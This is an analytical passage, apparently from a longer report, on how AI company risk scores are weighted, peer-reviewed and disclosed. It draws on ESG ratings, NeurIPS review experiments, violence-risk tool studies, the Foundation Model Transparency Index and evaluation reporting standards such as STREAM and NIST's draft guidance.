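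Credit ratings can be checked against a fairly clear outcome, whether the borrower defaults. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance lack such an outcome, and Berg (2025) argues in *Aggregate Confusion* that ESG raters will continue to disagree without a single measurable one. AI risk scores seem closer to ESG ratings in this respect.

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, too few to estimate its six domain weights statistically. For path analysis, a related statistical method, the OECD handbook cites a recommendation of 10 to 20 cases for each quantity to be estimated. By that standard, estimating six weights would take 60 to 120 companies.

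### Weights set by the user

Some indices let readers choose the weights. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares well-being across countries, lets visitors decide how much each topic counts. Stanford University's AI vibrancy tool does the same for national AI activity, although it doesn't measure risk. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 36 countries and 42 indicators in eight groups. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, Vanessa Parli, the institute's director of research, says people have different views about what defines a country's position in AI.

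Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* still needs default weights, which many users will probably never change. The defaults are based on its team's assessment of what matters, and the December 2024 version of *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* adds that a panel of experts was consulted. With these weights, the United States has ranked first every year since 2018. The designers also choose the indicators, so users cannot give weight to anything the designers left out.

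For AI risk, user-set weights would suit questions of value better than questions of fact. A hospital and a bank can reasonably differ about how bad a privacy breach is compared with wrong medical advice. But most users know less than the designer about factual questions, such as how much an outside test reduces the chance of a catastrophe. A single weight usually mixes the two kinds of question. A scorer could ask users how much they care about each kind of harm and have experts estimate the effect of each practice, though the experts would still need evidence.

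Companies can use the sliders too. Calder could truthfully advertise that it ranks first for customers who care mainly about testing.

### No total at all

A scorer can also publish the separate marks without combining them, as Gray Swan does with its rates for different hazards. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend a compromise in which readers use a composite together with its parts. A colour-coded table in the OECD handbook shows why this helps, since Finland leads the handbook's technology index with 74 out of 100 but has only 19 for patents.

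People who have to choose one supplier will still combine the marks somehow, often without noticing how. One option is to set a minimum for every mark. A buyer who rejects any company with a mark below 50 would choose Ashdown, which ranks second both with equal weights and according to the expert panel. The choice of minimum then matters as much as the choice of weights would have, because all three companies pass if the minimum is 30.

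Few readers will work through a long table of separate marks, and journalists may pick out whichever one makes the best headline.

### Sensitivity analysis

The methods disagree about the three companies, and so do two kinds of average with the same weights.

| Method | Ashdown | Brightwell | Calder | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 65 | 55 | Brightwell, Ashdown, Calder |
| Expert panel | 60 | 56.25 | 63.75 | Calder, Ashdown, Brightwell |
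| Principal components | 60.0 | 64.8 | 55.2 | Brightwell, Ashdown, Calder |
| Most favourable weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Equal weights, geometric mean | 59.9 | 58.9 | 50.1 | Ashdown, Brightwell, Calder |

A scorer can report how much the ranking changes under different sets of weights instead of defending one set. The OECD handbook sets out a procedure for this.

1. List the choices that someone could reasonably have made differently, such as which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, how to scale the marks, how to set the weights and how to combine the results.
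2. Give each option a probability. The handbook's example has three scales, three weighting methods, three ways of combining indicators and 20 experts, and may leave out one indicator.
3. Draw one option for every choice at random, then recompute all the scores and ranks. Changing everything at once reveals effects that occur only in combination.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Report each country's or company's median rank and a range of ranks, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws.
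6. Calculate which choices matter most. For each choice, the analyst fixes one option, averages the rank over all the other choices, and measures how much this average changes from option to option.

The last step has a simple formula. If Y is a company's rank and Xᵢ is one of the choices, the share of the variation due to that choice alone is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average rank with that choice fixed. If the shares add up to much less than one, the choices mostly matter in combination.

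For the three invented companies, suppose that only the weights vary, every combination is equally likely and the scorer uses an ordinary average. Ashdown comes second in about 94% of draws, so its range is just second place. Brightwell comes first in 65% and last in 31%, and Calder comes first in 31% and last in 66%, so both have a range from first to third. A reader can be fairly confident about Ashdown's rank and should ask how much testing matters before comparing the other two. (The 57% chance that Anthropic ranks above OpenAI in the SaferAI study comes from the same kind of calculation.)

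In the handbook's technology index, Finland ranks first under all five weighting methods, but Norway's rank ranges from 5th to 16th. When the analysts also varied the other choices, countries moved by almost three places on average. By itself, the way of combining the indicators explained about 25% of the variation in this average shift, and the weighting method only 4%. The weighting method's share rose to 33% when the analysts included its combined effects with other choices. They concluded that the index would not be a robust measure if experts really disagreed this much about how to build it.

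The rankings were much more stable in a second analysis that allowed only weighted averages. That restriction may be reasonable if everyone agrees that strengths should offset weaknesses. But a scorer could make a ranking look robust by declaring most of the alternatives unreasonable, so readers need to know which ones the scorer left out.

Sensitivity analysis can drop indicators from a score, but it cannot supply missing ones. If a score has no indicator for how a company uses its models internally, no set of weights will reveal a danger there.

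Bad evidence is just as hard to fix. Suppose Calder's 90 for testing comes from its own unchecked statement and the true mark is 50. Ashdown would then have higher marks than Calder on all three indicators and rank above it under any weights. The analysis above would still put Calder first in nearly a third of draws, because every draw uses the same false mark. Analysts can account for data errors if they know roughly how large they are, but a company that misleads a scorer doesn't disclose this. The handbook states that robustness is certainly not enough for a sensible composite.

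### Are weights the main problem?

ESG ratings are the best available comparison, because several agencies rate hundreds of the same companies and often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' 2014 ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas the paper gives a figure of 0.99 for credit ratings.

They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They then split the disagreement between each pair of agencies into scope, measurement and weight. Scope is the part due to categories that only one agency covers. Measurement is the difference that remains on shared categories when both agencies are given the same weights, so it must come from the marks. Weight is the rest of the disagreement.

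| Source of disagreement | Average share |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weight | 6% |

The agencies' weights did differ. For example, KLD and Moody's shared none of their three most important categories. But different weights have little effect when a company's marks are similar across categories. Weights matter so much in the invented example because the company with the best testing has the worst governance and openness.

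The agencies' measurements differed even on simple facts. The correlation between agencies was only 0.59 on whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board, and two agencies' marks on lobbying were negatively correlated. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a good mark in one category tended to give it good marks in others. This effect accounted for about 15% of the variation in category marks. One possible cause is that some agencies refuse to give a good mark on an indicator if the company did not answer the relevant question.

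The 6% share for weight depends partly on how the researchers defined scope, measurement and weight. They acknowledge that leaving out a category could count as giving it a weight of zero. On that view, designers' decisions about what to include and how much it counts explain 44% of the disagreement. Weight's share also ranged from −10% to 22% between pairs of agencies, and was negative where differences in weight partly cancelled differences in scope. In an alternative calculation, scope contributed as much as measurement, but weight still contributed little.

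No comparable study of AI risk scores seems to exist. The SaferAI study and the AI Safety Index cover too few of the same companies to allow one, and the index's reviewers do not publish their weights within each domain.

Some of the findings probably do apply to AI. Like ESG raters, AI scorers judge company documents and questionnaires, so they may show a rater effect too. Scope may matter even more than it does for ESG ratings, because AI scores differ widely in what they cover. Measurement might matter less between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, because they share some of their evidence.

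Weights can still decide the order of companies with close scores, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the SaferAI study. Berg and colleagues explain differences across hundreds of companies, but headlines about AI scores are often about which of two companies came first.

The ESG figures also measure only how much the agencies disagree, so they would not reveal an important practice that all six underweighted. For the same reason, making AI scorers adopt common weights would not show that the weights were right. It would probably not bring their results much closer together either if they still interpreted the same evidence differently. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) later opposed standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, leave companies able to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones.

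## What peer review can and cannot establish

If scorers disagree mainly about how to interpret evidence, having other experts check the ratings may help more than changing the weights. Peer review is the usual way to do this, and both SaferAI and EuroSafeAI appeal to it. How much credibility it adds to a risk score depends on what the reviewers can see and whether they require evidence that the score tracks danger.

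### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer normally receives a manuscript and whatever data its authors attach, and can check whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the work fits earlier research, whether the statistics are correct and whether the authors admit the main limits. These checks can catch many of the problems a risk score may have. For example, a reviewer of CORTEX, the score based on recorded AI incidents, could have noticed that its incident counts do not add up.

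Individual ratings are harder to check, even when they are public. The SaferAI study has 780 of them. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), summarised in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers without extra training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript. At that pace, a reviewer of the SaferAI study would have about eight seconds for each rating, so in practice they would check a sample. If 39 of the 780 ratings (5%) were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have a 65% chance of including at least one error, but would include only one on average. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error, and Stelling and colleagues themselves say that the boundary between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" is not always sharp.

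Peer reviewers cannot supply facts that companies keep private. For example, the Future of Life Institute cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it. A reviewer could only point out that this information matters. Some outside reviewers of company risk reports do get confidential access, which makes their work more like an audit.

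### Four practices called peer review

People use the term for at least four different practices.

| Practice | Example | What the experts judge | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal or conference review | NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference | the manuscript | recommend acceptance or rejection |
| Checking among co-authors | SaferAI study | each other's marks | change the marks before publication |
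| Grading panel | AI Safety Index | the companies | set the grades |
| Invited comment on a draft | International AI Safety Report | the draft | suggest changes |

Journal and conference review is the only form of review in which someone other than the authors chooses the reviewers and decides whether to publish. Co-authors can catch slips and inconsistent marks by checking each other's work. When a company updated its framework during the SaferAI study, for instance, the researchers also rechecked other companies' marks. But colleagues who share an assumption have little reason to question it, and they may also share a conflict of interest. The study's researchers were all affiliated with SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework, so checking each other's work could not make G42's mark independent.

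The Future of Life Institute says it chose its panel members for their expertise and their lack of conflicts of interest. Independence from the companies is valuable in people who grade them, but if the panel members also reviewed the index's method, they would partly be judging their own work. One member did criticise the method, calling the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute printed the remark in its section on limitations.

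Inviting comments on a draft, as the International AI Safety Report does, can bring in far more expertise than three referees have. But the writers decide which comments to act on, so readers can't tell from a long list of commenters how many were satisfied with the final text.

Journal and conference review is the only one of these practices that researchers have tested in large experiments.

### Two committees for the same papers

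In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submitted papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Reviewers in the second experiment did not know that another committee had the same paper.

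| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print the 2014 disagreement as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%.)

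The chance figures come from a simple formula. If two committees each accept papers at random with probability p, they disagree on a share

2p(1 − p)

of them, which is 35.1% at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance with the other, compared with 15% for a paper it rejected. Acceptance therefore says something about a paper, though probably less than most readers assume. The 2021 figures also count as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

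Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. Counting those cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Committees also consider how novel and interesting a paper is, so they can disagree without either being wrong about the facts. But some of the disagreements were about correctness. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them, one as a "spotlight", a distinction few papers receive. In two more cases, the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal. The committees agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with only three in common.

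Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score depends on the reviewer. They modelled each score as

score = quality of the paper + strictness of the reviewer + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

After the researchers adjusted for how strict each reviewer was, paper quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation in scores. They then counted the papers' citations over the following seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. The researchers conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The lack of correlation among accepted papers may be partly a statistical effect, because their scores are all fairly high and so vary less. Citations also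 measure influence, which a badly flawed paper can have. Still, passing conference review is better evidence that a scorer's method has no glaring fault than that the method is good.

More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree because both chose the papers with the most references.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the rate of disagreement hardly changed, so growth alone had not made decisions noticeably more arbitrary. Neither experiment covers conference review in 2025 or 2026. Language models can now write both papers and reviews, which could have raised or lowered the rate of disagreement.

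### Errors planted in manuscripts

The NeurIPS experiments cannot show how many faults reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained. Researchers at medical journals avoided this problem by deliberately adding faults to papers before review.

In the largest of these experiments, 607 BMJ reviewers agreed to take part, and the researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that 418 to 522 reviewers read each paper and found, on average, 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. They most often reported biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments.

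Most papers have more than one reviewer, which helps catch errors. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers would together find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others and the reviewers would tend to find the same ones.

An earlier experiment by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, described in *The Peer Review Process*, had a similar result. They added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. One reviewer later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. A report can therefore list fewer errors than the reviewer saw, and three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper. A short list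 is more of a problem when the authors may revise and resubmit, since they can fix the three listed flaws and leave the others.

Faults also remain in published papers after peer review. *The present and future of peer review* cites research that found 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

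Training reviewers does not seem to help much. Four randomised trials with 616 reviewers found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. Checklists look more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested one on 119 manuscripts, each assessed on nine aspects of reporting. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial got an average of 6.39 aspects right with an online checklist, compared with 5.03 under the journals' usual review. The study tested whether reviewers could tell that a report was incomplete, which is easier than telling whether the research was sound.

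Reviewers may also find some kinds of error much more easily than others. Arthur's preliminary study, *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, found that BMJ reviewers dealt effectively with errors in a study itself but were much less aware of errors in the beliefs behind it. For a company risk score, one such belief is that a better policy document means less danger. A reviewer could verify every sum in the SaferAI study without questioning that belief.

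All of these experiments come from medicine, where researchers largely agree on what makes a good trial. AI risk scoring has no comparable agreement, so its reviewers probably have a harder job.

### 445 benchmarks that passed review

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a systematic review of benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*. (Mushkani's paper on the AI Pluralism Index has the same main title but is unrelated.) They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. All 445 had been peer-reviewed.

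| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others of the same kind | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design reflects what users want. Of the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. AI alignment benchmarks often had this problem, with targets such as "harmlessness" that people understand differently.

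Reviewers could notice these gaps without access to private evidence, because the paper itself shows whether a table lacks error bars or whether there is any explanation of why the questions measure safety. Referees and organisers at these six conferences still accepted about 207 papers that offered no evidence of validity. This weakens the argument that a peer-reviewed score deserves trust, which works only if referees treat such missing evidence as a fault. Mushkani's own paper reached conference proceedings before he had reported any reliability figures for his index.

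Bean and colleagues cannot tell whether peer review improved the 445 benchmarks they studied, because they left out benchmarks that companies had released without formal review. The unreviewed ones may well be worse. Their ratings are also imperfect. When two experts separately coded 46 of the papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 out of 1. But it would take a great deal of miscoding to turn 16% into a majority. The review has also passed peer review, since *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists it among the papers in the benchmark track of NeurIPS 2025.

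A benchmark can also lose validity after peer review. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones have entered their training data. No review before publication can detect this. Company scores can similarly lose validity once companies adapt their policies to the criteria.

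### Designers who test their own scores

Even if referees demanded evidence that a score predicts harm, that evidence would usually come from the scorer. Psychiatry and criminal justice have faced this situation for decades. Clinicians there use violence-risk tools to rate how likely a patient or prisoner is to offend, and the ratings can influence whether someone is released. The tools' designers publish some of the studies on how well the tools work.

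Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, compared these studies with studies by other people. They gathered results for nine common tools from 83 studies, which covered 104 samples and 30,165 people. As their measure of accuracy, they used the diagnostic odds ratio:

DOR = odds of a high-risk rating among people who later offended / odds of a high-risk rating among people who did not.

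A useless tool has an odds ratio of 1. In the main analysis, which counted moderate ratings as high, the ratio was 6.22 when a designer of the tool was among the study's authors and 3.08 when none was. Suppose a tool gives a high-risk rating to half of the people who never offend. It would give the same rating to about 75% of those who do offend if its ratio were 3.08, and to about 86% if its ratio were 6.22.

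The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but only 12 of the samples came from designers' studies. When the researchers adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnic composition of the samples, the result became borderline (p = 0.08). When they counted moderate ratings as low instead of high, they found no clear effect. The finding is suggestive, so it doesn't establish the factor of two as a general rule.

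Singh and colleagues describe the effect as specific to peer-reviewed journals, but their data can't support that because only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals. Within journals, though, the ratios were 6.13 and 3.09, so peer review had clearly not removed the difference.

Some possible reasons for the designers' better results are innocent. Designers know their tool well, so they may train raters better and follow the manual more closely. They may also test the tool on the people and offences it was built for. Three-quarters of their samples concerned violent offences only, compared with 42% of the other samples. If these are the reasons, the designers' figures are accurate for ideal conditions but too optimistic for everyday use.

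More worryingly, designers may leave disappointing results unpublished, or their expectations may influence the raters. Designers can earn money from manuals, training courses and expert testimony, and a successful tool helps their careers. Singh and colleagues found no sign that differences in training or in agreement between raters explained the effect, but many of the studies gave too little detail to test this properly.

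Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether studies by a tool's designers report higher accuracy. Blair and colleagues found that they do. Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had co-written two of the tools in question, found no difference, and neither did Guy in a thesis supervised by designers of other tools. It is uncomfortable that both reviews that found no difference had links to designers, though this may be a coincidence, since the three reviews used different statistics and different sets of studies.

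None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators stated this conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals that published studies in the analysis asked authors to declare conflicts. Some authors may have declared the conflict to a journal that did not print it. In either case, an editor could have found the conflict by comparing the names on the paper with those on the tool's manual.

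This is the closest available evidence on what happens when AI scorers validate their own scores. Like AI risk scores, violence-risk tools combine many judgements into a number or category that represents the danger of serious harm, and their designers want them to succeed. The main difference is that outsiders have tested violence-risk tools against later events in dozens of studies, while nobody has produced a similar body of tests for company scores such as the AI Safety Index. A scorer running the first such test would have more freedom than the designers of violence-risk tools, because there is no standard outcome like a criminal conviction and the scorer could choose which incidents count. The software-security score EPSS also did better in its developers' tests than in an outside test, although the outside test used a different outcome.

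Having many studies does not guarantee a clear answer either. Ten years after the work on studies by tool designers, *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) still described the extent and quality of the evidence on such tools as uncertain.

Singh and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose their interests and register their studies in advance. Registration would be especially useful for AI scores, because a scorer could not quietly drop a test that went badly. Having outsiders run the test would be even better.

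### What review can improve

Peer review can improve a score without certifying it. *The present and future of peer review* points out that people disagree about what review is for. The record of peer review looks better if the aim is to make research clearer and easier to criticise.

The evidence that peer review improves reporting is modest. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review based on reporting guidelines may have improved papers slightly, though the result was not conclusive. Review probably also has an effect before any reviewer sees the paper, because a scorer who expects to be asked why governance counts for 25% of the score has a reason to write down an answer, and may discover while writing it that the answer is weak.

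Referees can also make a scorer's assumptions visible. A referee of the SaferAI study could have asked for a sensitivity analysis and a second, independent rating of a few frameworks. A referee of the AI Safety Index could ask for the panel's individual grades, anonymized. The scorers could do all of this without any company's cooperation. Bean and colleagues have turned their recommendations into a checklist for benchmark designers. The items include stating which aspects of a phenomenon a benchmark leaves out and reporting the uncertainty of every main result. They suggest that designers publish the checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. Most of it would suit risk scores just as well, and results with medical checklists suggest that even inexperienced reviewers could use it.

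Some conferences publish their reviews, which starts a public record of criticism. In 2021, NeurIPS released the reviews of all accepted papers and let authors decide whether to release the reviews of rejected ones. Readers can see which objections the referees raised, including those the authors never resolved. For a risk score, published reviews would be more informative than a statement that experts had reviewed it.

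Much of the criticism of AI measurement has developed without formal review. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half were from 2023 or later. They found these publications by following references from one paper to the next, partly because a search of scientific databases would have missed the preprints in which much of the debate took place. They looked only for criticism, so their collection cannot show how many benchmarks are sound.

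Critics need something specific to criticise. They can dispute an individual mark in the SaferAI study, but they cannot dispute an individual panel member's grade in the AI Safety Index because those grades are confidential.

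## What public disclosure and open evaluation can and cannot establish

Critics can work only with what a scorer publishes, and different checks need different material. Outsiders need the weights to recompute a total score, but they can't use them to check whether two raters agreed.

### Levels of disclosure

| What the scorer publishes | What outsiders can do with it | SaferAI study | AI Safety Index |
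|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | Criticise the choice of what to score | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and item scores | Recompute the total | Yes | Domain grades only |
| Evidence and reasons | Contest a particular mark | For all 780 marks | Evidence, with some reviewers' comments |
| Individual raters' grades | Measure how well raters agree | No | No |
| Tests and code | Rerun the evaluation | Runs no tests | Uses other organisations' public benchmarks |

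An evaluation is open if the evaluator discloses enough for outsiders to rerun or contest it. The SaferAI study meets this definition. For each mark, Stelling and colleagues provide quotations, reasons and a suggestion for improvement.

Public disclosure lets a reader dispute a single mark. One criterion gives companies marks for explaining why they leave certain risks out of their frameworks, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on it. Cohere, which came last in the study, got 10%, although it did explain why it leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and AI systems that copy themselves. It wrote that research on how likely these dangers are is still methodologically immature. On SaferAI's scale, 10% means "barely acknowledged", and a reader could fairly think that an explicit reason deserves more. SaferAI could reply that immature research is a poor excuse for ignoring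 a possible catastrophe. Judging by the weights in the July 2025 grading sheet, this criterion counts for about 5% of the total score. Raising Cohere's mark from 10% to 50% would add 2 points to its overall score of 8% and put it about level with Naver.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the grading sheets and the companies' full survey answers for its AI Safety Index, so someone who thinks Meta deserves better than a C- for its safety framework can read the same evidence as the reviewers. But each grade covers a whole domain, so nobody outside the panel can tell which passage lowered it.

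Because individual grades are confidential, readers also can't see how far the reviewers agreed. A company averages 2.0 if three reviewers all give it a C, or if they give it an A, a C and an F. The same average could therefore mean that the experts agree the company is mediocre or that they disagree about whether it is excellent or failing.

Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, especially about companies they may have to deal with later. Removing their names from the grades might not protect them. The institute names all seven panel members and assigns domains by expertise, so readers could often guess who gave which grade. The institute could avoid this problem by publishing one measure of agreement for the whole panel.

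### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Critics used published indicators to mount a serious challenge to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford University team launched in October 2023. The index measures disclosure, not danger, but its team builds it much like a company risk score. For the first edition, the team defined 100 yes/no indicators, collected public information on ten companies and let the companies object to their scores before publication. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

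In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), researchers from EleutherAI, which develops open language models, replied that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Machine learning researchers usually call a model transparent if its developers release the model, the data and the evaluation procedures, but by EleutherAI's count a developer who prioritized these releases could score as low as 30%. Releasing a model's weights helped a developer earn six points, yet OpenAI earned five of the six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. GPT-4 scored 48 in total, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

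EleutherAI's main example was BLOOM-Z, a model that an international research collaboration had released openly. More than ten indicators made no sense for such a model. For instance, its makers could not report how many people it affected without tracking everyone who downloaded it. The critics also found scoring mistakes. For example, the index gave BLOOM-Z no point for reporting who owned the computers used to build it, although the model's paper reports this. With their corrections, BLOOM-Z scored 85, 31 points above the highest score in the published index.

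Some of the critics had worked on BLOOM-Z, and the others belonged to institutions that had taken part in it, so they had a stake in the result. But anyone could check their corrections against the published indicators. The critics also had to correct their own mistake of overlooking a point the index gives for releasing weights.

EleutherAI could not check the scoring process from the published scores. The index's raters had settled their disagreements before publication, and the team did not report how much the scores changed after companies objected. EleutherAI asked for error bars that reflect disagreement between raters, and for a public record of each change and who approved it.

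The team has published two more editions since then.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who supplied the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Several changes in 2025 match EleutherAI's criticism, though the team may have had other reasons for them. The team now describes the index as a measure of companies' transparency and no longer scores Hugging Face, the company to which it had attributed BLOOM-Z. It dropped an indicator on government inquiries, under which developers had lost a point even if no government had contacted them. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, also made several indicators harder to satisfy so that companies would have to disclose something useful.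 But open weights still count for one indicator in 100, and companies still get credit for disclosing ways to detect AI-generated content, although EleutherAI had objected that no working method existed for text.

EleutherAI had also warned that companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documentation. The 2025 results give this some support. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the team, and they conclude that scores depend a good deal on a company's effort. The documentation can still be useful. In 2024, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training.

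Wan and colleagues interpret the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 as a decline in transparency, but it also reflects stricter indicators and a different set of companies, including newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14. Some companies do disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Measuring how much of the fall comes from reduced disclosure would require scoring the 2025 disclosures on the original indicators. An outsider could do this because both sets of indicators are public.

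The main dispute is about what transparency means, and more disclosure would not settle it. EleutherAI's researchers would give GPT-4 a score of 0 for research transparency, because nobody could reproduce the model from what OpenAI published. A business choosing a supplier might care more about terms of service and usage policies, about which OpenAI had published a lot. Because their priorities differ, the researchers and the business could agree on every item in the index and still disagree about the total.

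### Reporting standards for evaluations

Risk scores for models rely on test results, but developers often don't report how they ran the tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only 22 or 23 would apply to a typical test.

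| Group of criteria | Number | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | how closely human graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | how well people did on the same test |
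| Interpretation of results | 5 | how long the company had to study the results before release |

These details can change what a result means. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published biology benchmark with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but it would mislead anyone who compared the result with scores on the original version without knowing about the change. A company can also make a model look less dangerous than it is by testing it only with its safeguards switched on, because users may find ways around them.

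Third parties can use STREAM to assess companies' reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports that companies published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. But McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to judge only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion by clearly describing a poor test.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance for comment, AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks on any subject. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and has three parts: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Commenting on the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make a model's reliability a separate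 objective, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can estimate uncertainty more precisely.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), produced by ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, builds on the NIST draft. It gives more guidance than STREAM on whether a test measures the right thing. Evaluators should define what they want to measure, state what they leave out, justify their choice of test and, where possible, read the questions themselves. If software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover interpreting results, testing safeguards against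 attack or testing AI agents, all of which matter for a risk score.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies to evaluations of every kind. The department proposes that evaluators disclose at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. (If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually give a more precise answer.)

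These standards are for tests, but the Canadian list also suits company scores. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute gives an uncertainty range for its scores.

### Results that are reproducible but wrong

Outsiders who rerun an evaluation with the same tests and code will repeat its mistakes. Evaluators often use an AI model to judge another model's answers. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic noted in a November 2026 paper on gaps in safety testing that such a judge may rate an answer that contains harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning.

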